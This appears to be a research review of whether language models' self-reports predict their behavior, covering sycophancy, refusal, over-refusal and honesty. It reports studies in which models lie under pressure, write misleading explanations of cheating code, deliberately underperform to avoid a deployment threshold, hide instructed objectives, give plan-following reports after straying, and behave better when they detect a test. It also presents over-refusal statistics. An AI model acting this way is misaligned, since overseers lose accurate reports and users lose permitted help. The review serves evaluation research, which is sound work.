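In the sycophancy task, the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then sees the dilemma again, along with a user's claim that the opposite answer is the more ethical choice. The score is how often the model switches. In the risk task, the model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and the first bad card deducts points and ends the game.

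The table compares the direction that research on people would predict with what the 12 models showed as a group. The first column of figures covers all the tasks, including tests of honesty and social bias.

| Self-reported trait | Associations in the human direction | Switching: people / models | Risk-taking: people / models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 50% | less / less | more / no clear effect |
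| Conscientiousness | 52% | unclear / less | less / no clear effect |
| Extraversion | 58% | more / no clear effect | more / no clear effect |
| Agreeableness | 62% | more / no clear effect | less / no clear effect |
| Neuroticism | 45% | more / less | unclear / no clear effect |
| Self-regulation | 55% | more / no clear effect | less / no clear effect |

No trait did reliably better than the 50 percent expected by chance. About 24 percent of associations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those went in the same direction as in humans.

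Questionnaires can still be useful if they predict behavior in the opposite direction from the human pattern, and 24 percent is well above the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. But the direction differed between groups of models. Higher self-rated agreeableness went with less switching among the smaller models and more switching among the larger ones. Both results were significant, and they cancel out in the overall figure. Someone would have to measure a model's behavior first to know how to interpret its self-description.

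Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested how clearly the persona showed in self-ratings and behavior. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a model had been given the persona by about 52. The same rise in switching multiplied the odds by 1.03, and by about 1.4 with the prompt style that had the largest effect. A self-regulation persona raised self-rated self-regulation but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

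The tasks may explain part of this. A one-word answer leaves no room for an agreeable manner, and kindness doesn't require anyone to change their mind about a moral dilemma that has no agreed answer. The card task instructs the model to maximize its points, which turns the choice into arithmetic. If g good cards earn a points each and b bad cards cost d points each, turning over another card after n good ones pays on average only while

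(g − n) × a > b × d

If 28 good cards each add 10 points and 4 bad cards each subtract 30, the best number to turn over is 16. A model that calculates this will choose 16 whether or not it describes itself as careful.

Personas change some kinds of caution. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran classic psychology experiments on models, found that each of two personas sharply reduced refusals compared with no persona. The plain-language summary of *The Personality Illusion* for the ICML 2026 conference describes personas as affecting behavior much less than they affect self-reports. That conclusion is safer than claiming that personas don't affect behavior at all.

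### Questions about one specific behavior

Several of the same researchers then tested whether the questions were the problem. Kocielnik and colleagues gave 11 models questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts people's behavior from what they say they intend to do in a particular situation. Each task had two policies, and every question named one of them. For sycophancy, the policies were to judge independently and to defer when uncertain. The model rated its intention to follow the policy, and the researchers scored how closely its behavior matched. They repeated this about 54 times per model and task, varying the temperature, random seed and system prompt.

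| Task | Report and behavior, same conversation | Report and behavior, separate conversations | Stability of behavior between the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |

The figures are within-model correlations, averaged across models. In the same conversation, the specific questions correlated far more strongly with behavior than the Big Five, whose best correlations with sycophancy, risk-taking and honesty were .06 or .07.

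For sycophancy, the advantage disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The self-reports stayed fairly similar (.59), but the behavior changed. The models almost never switched after answering questions about judging independently, while several of the same models switched 75 to 100 percent of the time in a fresh conversation. The questions had evidently worked as a mild instruction, so the apparent self-knowledge was the model following a policy it had just read.

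Models' stated intentions predicted their implicit bias across conversations, but in the opposite direction. On another version of the implicit association test, the more strongly models said they intended to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped their answers were. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and show more of it, and they think training produced both the stated intention and the bias.

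The scoring allows for a less interesting explanation. Suppose a model endorses sorting without bias, rejects relying on quick intuition, and gives the same stereotyped answers whichever policy the questions named. Its behavior then matches the policy it rejected and contradicts the one it endorsed, which is enough to produce a strong negative correlation. If so, the finding shows only that models deny a bias they have, much as Bai, Wang and colleagues found.

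The two papers disagree less than it may seem. Both found that Big Five scores poorly predict what a model will do in a given task, and that personas change self-descriptions more than behavior. Neither found a self-report that reliably predicts sycophancy in a new conversation. The later paper adds that self-reports can be related to behavior that training has firmly fixed, and that the earlier failure was partly due to the questions asked. It also found large differences between models. When all tasks were pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior across conversations.

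The formula above shows one reason specific questions can do better. As a trait covers more behaviors, its correlation with any one of them falls towards √ρ. If the behaviors correlate .04 on average, a perfect report of the trait would correlate only .20 with a single behavior, which is about the limit for broad traits in people. A question about the behavior itself avoids this loss. But the specific questions in this experiment also identified the policy at issue, while the Big Five items did not, so the comparison within one conversation exaggerates the benefit of being specific.

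Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports may still be useful for choosing between models. Their evidence is weak because it covers only 11 models, and Contreras found almost no relationship between self-reports and behavior across 25 models.

### Giving in to pushback

How often a model gives in depends on what the user says. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11 percent of their answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 percent when the user asserted something false. Asking a model whether it gives in therefore has no single right answer unless the question specifies the kind of pressure.

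A model can know the correct answer and still abandon it when a user challenges it. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) separately tested whether two models knew the facts users had misled them about. The models picked the true statement more than 95 percent of the time, even for conversations in which they had given in immediately. A model's confidence before the challenge is a better predictor of whether it will give in. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), this confidence helped predict which correct answers a model would drop, but Qwen3-4B still dropped 11.3 percent of the correct answers in which it had at least 90 percent confidence.

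Changing an answer isn't always a fault, either. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, k the rate at which the model drops right answers, and c the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. As *Room to Reconsider* points out, pushback then changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak

which is positive whenever a is below c / (c + k). On one set of science questions, this break-even point was 93.2 percent for Qwen3-4B. It started at 85.9 percent, so on balance the objections made it more accurate. A model that says it reconsiders when challenged may be describing this useful habit, the harmful one or both.

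A model asked whether it gives in when people push back will probably say no. On Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test, such general self-reports correlated only .03 with how often models gave in on different exam subjects.

A user can also show the model a question, such as one about an obscure point of property law, along with the correct answer and the objection the user plans to make, and ask how likely the model is to give in. Averaged by subject, these forecasts correlated .37 with the model's behavior. This is an improvement, but little of it seems to come from self-knowledge, because forecasts about a capable AI agent in general correlated .43 with the model's behavior and the measured behavior of other models correlated .67.

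Asking a model about pushback in general is therefore uninformative. Forecasts on specific items can help a developer find the subjects on which models tend to give in, but they don't replace measuring how often a particular model gives in.

### Following instructions and withholding judgment

There seems to be no direct test of whether models can report how faithfully they follow instructions. The closest is Blandfort and Pawar's airline policy test. Behavior on that test correlated .01 with general self-reports and .11 with forecasts based on the test items, but the test is too small for either figure to mean much.

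Asking a model whether it follows an instruction is hardly worthwhile when the result can be checked. With a limit of 100 words, for example, giving the instruction ten times and counting the words takes almost as little effort. A self-report would be more valuable when instructions conflict, as when a customer wants something that the company prohibits. But training also gives a model the most reason to describe itself as obedient to the rules in those cases.

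Asking a model whether it withholds its own judgment seems uninformative so far. Scores on Contreras's deference scale, which covers this habit, had no detectable relation to what human raters observed. But the raters agreed little with one another, so better measurements could change this conclusion.

### Refusing harmful requests

Asking a model to predict its own behavior works best for refusal, as long as the model sees the actual request. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent them the same request in a new conversation. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, from safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands, and each came in three wordings. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, grouped by how often the model actually refused the request.

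| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Consistently answered | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| Usually answered | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| Usually refused | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Consistently refused | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

The drop in the middle rows is larger than it looks. Each request had three wordings, so a model that "usually" answered a request generally answered two of the three. Someone who always predicted an answer to these requests would be right about 67 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 did no better than this near the borderline, and the Claude models did only somewhat better, on roughly 100 predictions each.

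Gondil concludes that models are rarely undecided, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40 and 60 percent. But each request had only three wordings with one response each, which can only give rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so the experiment could hardly have detected an undecided model. More samples of each request would show how many requests are borderline.

Accuracy also varied by topic. The Claude models predicted their responses to hate speech almost perfectly (98.9 to 100 percent), whereas all the models had trouble with weapons (85.6 to 91.9 percent). Gondil suggests that weapons are hard because legitimate questions about history and chemistry overlap with dangerous ones. GPT-5.2 had the most difficulty with hate speech (82.2 percent), so a topic that is easy for one model may be hard for another.

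Some models' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85 percent of its predictions, and 98.3 percent of those were correct. But GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence to 80 percent of its wrong predictions.

The results depend heavily on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline one part of a request and help with another, which Gondil's main analysis counts as refusing. If only complete refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy drops to 56.8 percent. Someone who asks a model whether it will refuse should therefore say whether partial help counts as a refusal.

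None of this establishes privileged access, because no outsider tried to make the same predictions. A simple rule that predicts refusal only at the two highest levels of harm might have done about as well. According to Gondil, models refused 0.3 percent of the borderline requests and 57 percent of the "likely harmful" ones. If they also refused everything at the highest level and nothing at the two lowest, the rule would be right about 93 percent of the time. This figure is rough because the true rates differ between models, but it is close to the best results in the table.

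A model's stated rules are much less reliable than its predictions about particular requests. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to describe their policy on each of 45 categories of harm, including any exceptions. Mittal then tested the models on 450 harmful prompts and 9,000 variations, such as versions in dialect, with misspellings or in other languages.

| Model | Categories with a claim of absolute refusal | Behavior consistent with those claims | Refusals, original prompts | Refusals, variations |
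|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 32% | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 26% | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 of 45 | 21% | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 78% | 94% | 75% |

The variations far outnumber the original prompts, so they account for most of the inconsistency. A model that refuses a request in plain English but accepts it in dialect isn't following its stated rule, though the rule may still describe how it treats ordinary wording. The stated policies of OpenAI's o4-mini appear to match its behavior best, but it declined to state a usable policy for 13 categories. Mittal also counted requests blocked by Microsoft's content filter as refusals by the model, which may have made o4-mini look more consistent than it is.

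A model's stated rule can help predict its behavior when the prohibition is clear. DeepSeek-V3.1 said that it refuses every request involving sexual violence, without exception. It could have been repeating rules from its training, but models mostly follow prohibitions this clear, and sexual violence was among the categories with the highest consistency. Even in the best categories, however, consistency averaged only about .66 to .72 once Mittal included the variations.

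DeepSeek-V3.1 made the same absolute claim about religious proselytizing. It then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism, and it complied with all ten original requests in that category. Mittal had asked it to describe its "safety policy" on proselytizing, which implies that it has one, and the model gave the strictest version. On borderline subjects, the rule a model states may reflect how the question was worded more than how the model will behave.

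Predictions about the exact request are more accurate, but they also become unreliable when the model's behavior varies. For example, Sonnet 4.5 was right only half the time when predicting its response to a question about the chemical ratios in common explosives.

Models also seem better at recognizing requests they would refuse than at thinking of them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, when asked to write questions it would refuse, produced far fewer usable ones than a method that worked from examples.

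Asking a model whether it will refuse a particular request is informative when the request is clearly acceptable or clearly forbidden, but only weakly informative near the borderline, where people most want to know. Asking for its general rule for refusing is useful mainly for the plainest prohibitions, and even then only for requests worded in ordinary ways.

### Refusing harmless requests

There may not yet be a study that asks models to predict whether they will refuse harmless requests chosen to look harmful. Gondil's safe and borderline requests come closest, but the models answered nearly all of them, so there were few wrongful refusals to predict.

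Llama 3.1 405B and Sonnet 4 described themselves as more cautious than they were. Llama wrongly predicted that it would refuse 31 percent of the requests it consistently answered. Sonnet 4 predicted 60 refusals that did not happen and failed to predict only 3 that did. This error could be flattering if training presents caution as a virtue, or unflattering if it presents over-refusal as a fault, so over-refusal is hard to rate on evaluativeness.

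Mittal ran the four models on prompts from OR-Bench, which contains requests that seem toxic but aren't. Refusal rates ranged from 30 percent for Llama-3.3-70B to 100 percent for o4-mini. But none of these prompts contributed to the count of broken rules, so the results don't show whether anyone could have predicted the refusals from the models' stated policies.

On this evidence, a model's general claim such as "I try not to refuse unnecessarily" is uninformative. Readers also can't infer over-refusal from how strict a model says it is about harmful requests, because the two tendencies are nearly unrelated. A model's prediction of whether it will refuse a particular request might be informative, as it is for other refusals, but sending the request takes no longer than asking.

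### Hedging, disclaimers and risk

Of the behaviors that make up caution, models seem most likely to report their use of disclaimers correctly, at least in general terms. Disclaimers are part of verbosity, the only trait in Contreras's study with some sign of accurate self-reports. That evidence is thin, so asking a model about its disclaimers is weakly informative at best. There is no comparable test of hedging alone. One would be easy to run, because Zeng and colleagues already ask models how often features such as a given keyword will appear in their output, and they could be asked the same about a phrase like "consult a professional", though it would be even easier to count the phrase in 100 answers.

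A model's description of its own risk-taking is at best a weak guide to its choices. When the self-reports and choices came from separate conversations, the correlation was only .12, even with specific questions. Kocielnik and colleagues found one exception when they compared models with each other: models that described themselves as more neurotic turned over fewer cards on average. But this was one of eight such comparisons, with 11 models, and Han and colleagues had found no significant relationship between neuroticism and risk-taking. A model recently fine-tuned on risky choices, however, can usually report the change.

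Wrong self-reports could do the most damage in tool use, where they have also been least accurate. On Blandfort and Pawar's test of forbidden tool use, models' general self-reports had no correlation with their behavior (.00). When models saw the exact scenarios, the correlation was .06 for answers about themselves and .43 for answers about AI agents in general. The test has only ten conditions, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Still, a developer who wants to know which situations might lead an agent to break the rules would do better to ask a model what capable AI agents in general would do, then test the agent itself in the situations the model identifies.

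## Honesty and the problem of asking a model whether it is honest

A model that lies to users may also lie when asked whether it is honest, so a general claim of honesty is nearly worthless as evidence. Asking about wordiness doesn't raise this problem, since a model may be wrong about how wordy it is, but not because it is wordy. Models can often report correctly, however, whether a particular statement they made was a lie.

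### Honesty and its neighbors

Honesty here means saying what one believes to be true. It is easy to confuse with accuracy, calibration and openness about one's reasons. Suppose a manufacturer has recalled a kettle, and a shop uses a language model to answer customers.

| Property | What has to match | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | What the model says and what it takes to be true | It knows about the recall and tells a customer there was none |
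| Accuracy | What it takes to be true and the facts | It never learned of the recall and sincerely says there was none |
| Calibration | Its stated confidence and how often it is right | It claims 95 percent confidence in answers that are right 70 percent of the time |
| Openness about reasons | The reasons it gives and what determined its answer | It recommends a kettle for its design, when a note in its prompt about profit margins decided the matter |

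To test honesty, researchers need to know what a model takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from this belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs in the human sense, but this test requires only stable answers. Because the definition covers only statements, an assistant that fails to mention a product recall would not count as lying.

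### Why a claim of honesty is weak evidence

The worry about circularity amounts to an argument:

1. The answer to "Are you honest?" is one of the model's own statements.
2. A model's statement is evidence only if the model is honest.
3. Nobody yet knows whether this model is honest.
4. Therefore its answer is not evidence.

The mistake is in the claim that only honest speakers provide evidence. An answer is evidence whenever honest and dishonest models give it at different rates. Suppose 80 percent of models are honest, and an honest model says "I am honest" 99 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a dishonest one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is honest, given that it says so, is

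0.80 × 0.99 / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.807

The answer raises the probability that the model is honest from 80 to about 81 percent, so the argument is nearly right, though not strictly correct. Asking again would hardly help, since a model that has said yes once will probably say it again. A claim of honesty would raise the probability to 95 percent only if dishonest models made that claim about 21 percent of the time, which seems unlikely when developers train assistants to describe themselves as honest.

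An answer of "no, I am not honest" would be much more informative. With the same figures, a model that gives this answer has only a 44 percent chance of being honest. But fewer than 2 percent of models would give it.

The calculation treats a dishonest model as one that might lie about itself, but a model can also be sincere and mistaken. Most assistants that lie do so when something in the prompt pushes them to, such as an instruction to protect a company's image. In an ordinary chat, nothing pushes them to lie about their honesty, so they may sincerely report that they don't lie and be wrong about what they would do under pressure. If every dishonest model were like this, it would claim honesty as often as an honest model, and the claim would not change the probability that the model is honest. Blandfort and Pawar found that models are poor at this kind of forecast. The correlation between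 their general self-reports and how often they lied in different kinds of scenario was only .08.

### Measuring lies under pressure

Those scenarios come from MASK, which Ren's team at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The researchers ask the model about the claim three times without pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions to check that the belief is consistent. Separately, they give the model a prompt that creates a reason to lie. They may ask it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood or to invent statistics, or encourage it to hide a fact it was given privately in its instructions. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the statement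 made under pressure with the belief.

Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6 percent of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 percent for Grok 2. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation .87) but less honest (−.60).

The usual honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief also count toward it. These make up about 25 to 35 percent of responses, according to Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard from September 2025. This is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4 even though no model in the original comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases.

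Later Claude models score much higher. The figures for the last three models in the table come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's own published tests.

| Model | Examples | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | All 1,500 | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | All 1,500 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All 1,500 | 73.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 500 private | 95.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Public | 89.1 |
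| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public | 90.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Public | 95.4 |

The sets of examples seem about equally hard, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3 on the private ones. But the scores describe difficult cases, not everyday use, because people wrote the prompts specifically to make a group of older models lie.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt steered it toward a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked, the model was more willing to write it. Its reasoning showed that it recognized the claim as false but considered the request low-harm. In a separate audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations, however, the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A single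 answer to "Are you honest?" could not describe this change, because the model had become more honest about its own work but less honest when following instructions.

The moon landing example also shows that a model and a researcher may disagree about what counts as a lie. MASK uses situations in which false text could plausibly mislead somebody, but it does not check the model's intent in each case. A model that treats the task as writing on someone else's behalf could sincerely deny that it lies and still score badly. Anyone who asks a model about lying should specify whether false text written on request counts.

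Indirect questions may work better than direct ones. Ren and colleagues had models choose between many possible outcomes, including honest acts, such as admitting a costly mistake to a manager, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. They used these choices to calculate how much each model valued honesty. Models that valued it more lied less often, with a correlation of −.52 when the calculation included every example. This is a far stronger correlation than direct self-reports usually show, perhaps because the choices never require a model to call itself dishonest. Because the correlation is across models, the method can help rank them but cannot show how often any of them lies.

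### Asking about one statement

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether its responses to the pressure prompts had been honest. They worded this follow-up question to take the model out of its role and remove the reason to lie. Leaving out evasive responses, its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of cases.

That is better than guessing, but by less than it first appears. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent of all examples. If another 25 to 35 percent were evasive or lacked a consistent belief, then lies made up 59 to 68 percent of the rest, and a model that always confessed would have been right that often. But some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's automated labels, which agreed with human labels only 86.4 percent of the time.

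Models seem to report less accurately on their general behavior than on single statements. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about 23 habits, such as how they respond when they can't meet all of a user's constraints. The answers matched the models' most common behavior 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. That is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. GPT-4o's reports on single statements covered about 48 to 60 percent of the distance from always confessing to perfect agreement. The two experiments used different models and behaviors, so this comparison is only suggestive.

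There are good reasons to expect a model to report more accurately on whether it just lied than on how often it lies. The statement it just made is in the conversation, so the model only has to compare it with what it knows. The conversation contains no such record of how often the model lies. Asking about one statement can also remove the pressure that led the model to lie, whereas an accurate general answer has to take that pressure into account in advance. Judging a past statement doesn't require privileged access, since another model with the same knowledge could read the transcript and reach the same verdict.

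A model can have the evidence in view and still give an incomplete report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared autonomous agents' closing reports with records of what the agents had done. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had strayed from its original plan, the more its report reverted to that plan. A summary has to leave things out, so brevity alone isn't a sign of dishonesty. But a user who reads only the report may wrongly think the agent followed its plan.

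Whether a model admits a failure can also depend on accidents of training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to admit failed attempts. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions and neither rewarded nor penalized admissions, and repeated this training 20 times.

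The 20 versions solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26 and 90 percent of their failures. Changing how the computer grouped its calculations should have made no mathematical difference, but it moved the admission rate between 19 and 85 percent across six runs. Some versions also presented wrong answers as correct in 9 to 28 percent of failures. In a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the range was 2 to 59 percent.

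Feng and colleagues suspected that admissions varied because the reward did not depend on them, and tested this with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When training did not specify when to use the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 percent across versions. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 versions followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. One version's admission rate is therefore weak evidence about another's, even when both solve the task equally well. These models are far smaller than commercial assistants, but admissions also varied widely across eight retrainings of a 32-billion-parameter model.

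### Rewarding confessions separately

If admissions are unreliable because training ignores them, developers can reward them. This is difficult in ordinary training because a single score usually covers the whole response, so a response that admits a shortcut may score lower than one that hides it.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for addressing this problem. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers, a system message prompts it to then write a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that earned reward by cheating can therefore earn more by admitting it, without losing the original reward.

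In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong. These labels could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved without confessing 4.4 percent of the time. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, not just those in which the model misbehaved, so a developer cannot tell from this figure alone how likely the model is to confess after misbehaving. If the model had misbehaved in 40 percent of its responses, it would have failed to confess in 11 percent of those cases. If it had misbehaved in only 10 percent, it would have failed to confess in 44 percent of them.

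A model could try to deceive the judge of its confessions just as it deceives the judge of its answers. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of getting away with a trick. Training will favor the trick. In the confession, however, the model can simply point to the trick, which is easy for a judge to verify. Honesty earns more on average whenever

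P(judge accepts an honest confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial)

So the judge can make mistakes, as long as it accepts honest confessions more often than dishonest ones. OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak judge scoring both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all of its failures.

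The inequality also shows where the method could fail. A judge may be unable to check a denial about something that left no trace, such as whether the model consulted a source it claims to have used. A false denial may then succeed as often as the truth. The reward also can't make a model confess a mistake it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from this kind of confusion or from ambiguous instructions, and regards such errors as mostly benign. They are weak evidence that the model is insincere, but they can mislead a user who relies on the answer as much as a deliberate lie would.

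Models may also admit an act without admitting the motive. In a test where models were told they would not be deployed if they scored above 50 percent, the trained model's confessions seemed to get worse. Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found that most of the apparent failures were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold. They also warn that a model may confess honestly about what the developer asks but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

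Confession training also changes the network that produces the answers, so it could in principle affect how the model behaves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter to report honestly on the model's behavior and switching it off while the main model produces its answers.

### Hidden objectives

A harder test is whether a model will reveal a goal that its instructions told it to keep secret. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a false answer and then admitted it when asked. Li then gave the model longer tasks, some with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more.

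When asked directly, the original model always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted having one, and wrongly claimed to have one in at most 1 percent of the control cases. Further questioning of the fine-tuned model recovered 28 to 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. The results changed in only one of the four tasks when the model had a decoy objective it could mention instead.

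The training worked by making the model report its beliefs, not by teaching it the facts. Li also used very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to correctly call that answer false, against its own belief, mostly eliminated the effect on hidden objectives. Training it to incorrectly call the answer true, in line with its belief, largely restored the effect. This supports the distinction between honesty and accuracy, and suggests that developers could weaken a model's honesty by training it to admit errors it does not recognize.

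The results are weaker as evidence that models can report their behavior. The hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, and the model admitted having it whether or not it had acted on it. Confessing also meant disobeying an instruction to keep quiet, and the fine-tuning made the model somewhat less obedient. When system and user instructions conflicted, it followed the system instructions 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent.

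Training can also make models less likely to confess. The models in *AuditBench* (2026) admitted their hidden behaviors less often after being trained not to, even when asked questions that were not in that training. How much evidence a denial provides therefore depends on how the model was trained, which outsiders rarely know.

### Whether stated reasons include the real ones

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, known as a chain of thought. This reasoning can omit what determined the answer, even though it looks like a record of why the model answered as it did. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and, in cases where the hint influenced the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

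*Lie to Me* (2026) found that how often models acknowledged a hint depended strongly on its type. When a hint had influenced the answer, models acknowledged it in only 34.2 percent of cases if it worked through pressure to be consistent, compared with 73.8 percent if it involved the grader and 72.9 percent if it involved unethical information. Averaged across five hint types, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.8 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 74.6 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek's rate rose to 89.9 percent when each case counted equally, instead of each type, so a model's overall rate depends heavily on the mix of hints.

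Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged grader hints 96.4 percent of the time but sycophancy hints only 24.2 percent. Someone checking its reasoning for deference to the user would miss most cases. These omissions need not be lies. The model may not represent the hint as a cause of its answer, and if so, rewarding sincerity would not help.

Confessions have not solved this problem. Barak and colleagues tested whether another model could detect the influence of hints and biases more accurately by reading confessions. In many cases it did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some. The researchers point out that confessions are meant to report broken instructions, and following a hint may not break any.

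### What still has to be measured

Testing whether a model is honest in general requires putting it under pressure to lie and comparing its statements with its beliefs. The results should list lies, evasions and honest answers separately, because a model can raise its honesty score just by becoming evasive. They should also separate kinds of pressure, because Claude Mythos 5.1 improved on one form of honesty while getting worse on another.

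Reports about single acts are useful in practice, but developers have to measure how reliable they are. They can give the model tasks with known outcomes and count both the failures it doesn't report and the failures it reports but didn't commit. If they counted only the first kind, a model that reported failing every task would get a perfect score. Feng and colleagues' results suggest repeating this check after every retraining, even if the model's performance hasn't changed.

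Someone also has to compare the reports with the work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and explicitly tentative set of experiments in which the numbers in Claude Fable 5.2's explanations of its solutions differed from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. Peralice noticed this only on closer inspection, having at first thought that a grader had wrongly accused the model of cheating because its explanations sounded innocent.

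Fable 5.2 also cheated less in one environment when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, but cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about how the model's behavior changed. If models also lie less when they recognize a test, tests will overstate how honest they are in ordinary use.

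## What behavioral measurement adds and where it falls short

Running a model many times and counting what it does avoids the biases of self-description, but the count depends partly on chance and on the choice of situations, and the scorer may make mistakes. The count also describes only one version of the model under one set of prompts.

### How many runs a rate needs

If a model shows a behavior at a true rate p and a researcher scores n independent runs, the measured rate has a standard error of

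√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a behavior appears in 10 percent of 100 runs, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true rate from about 4 to 16 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

Serious misbehavior is often so rare that a researcher never sees it. The chance that a behavior with rate p never appears in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies this to an assistant that has a million conversations a day.

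| Runs without the behavior | Upper bound on its rate | Cases a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs, though users of this assistant would encounter it about 100 times a day. Even so, 1,000 runs without the behavior put an upper limit on how often it plausibly occurs in the tested situations, which a model's assurance that it never does something cannot do.

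These formulas overstate the precision of most tests, because runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. With k scenarios and m runs of each, the effective number of independent runs is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. If ρ is .5, running 25 scenarios 20 times each gives 500 runs but only about as much information as 48 independent ones. Writing more scenarios usually helps more than repeating the old ones.

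### Differences that only counting reveals

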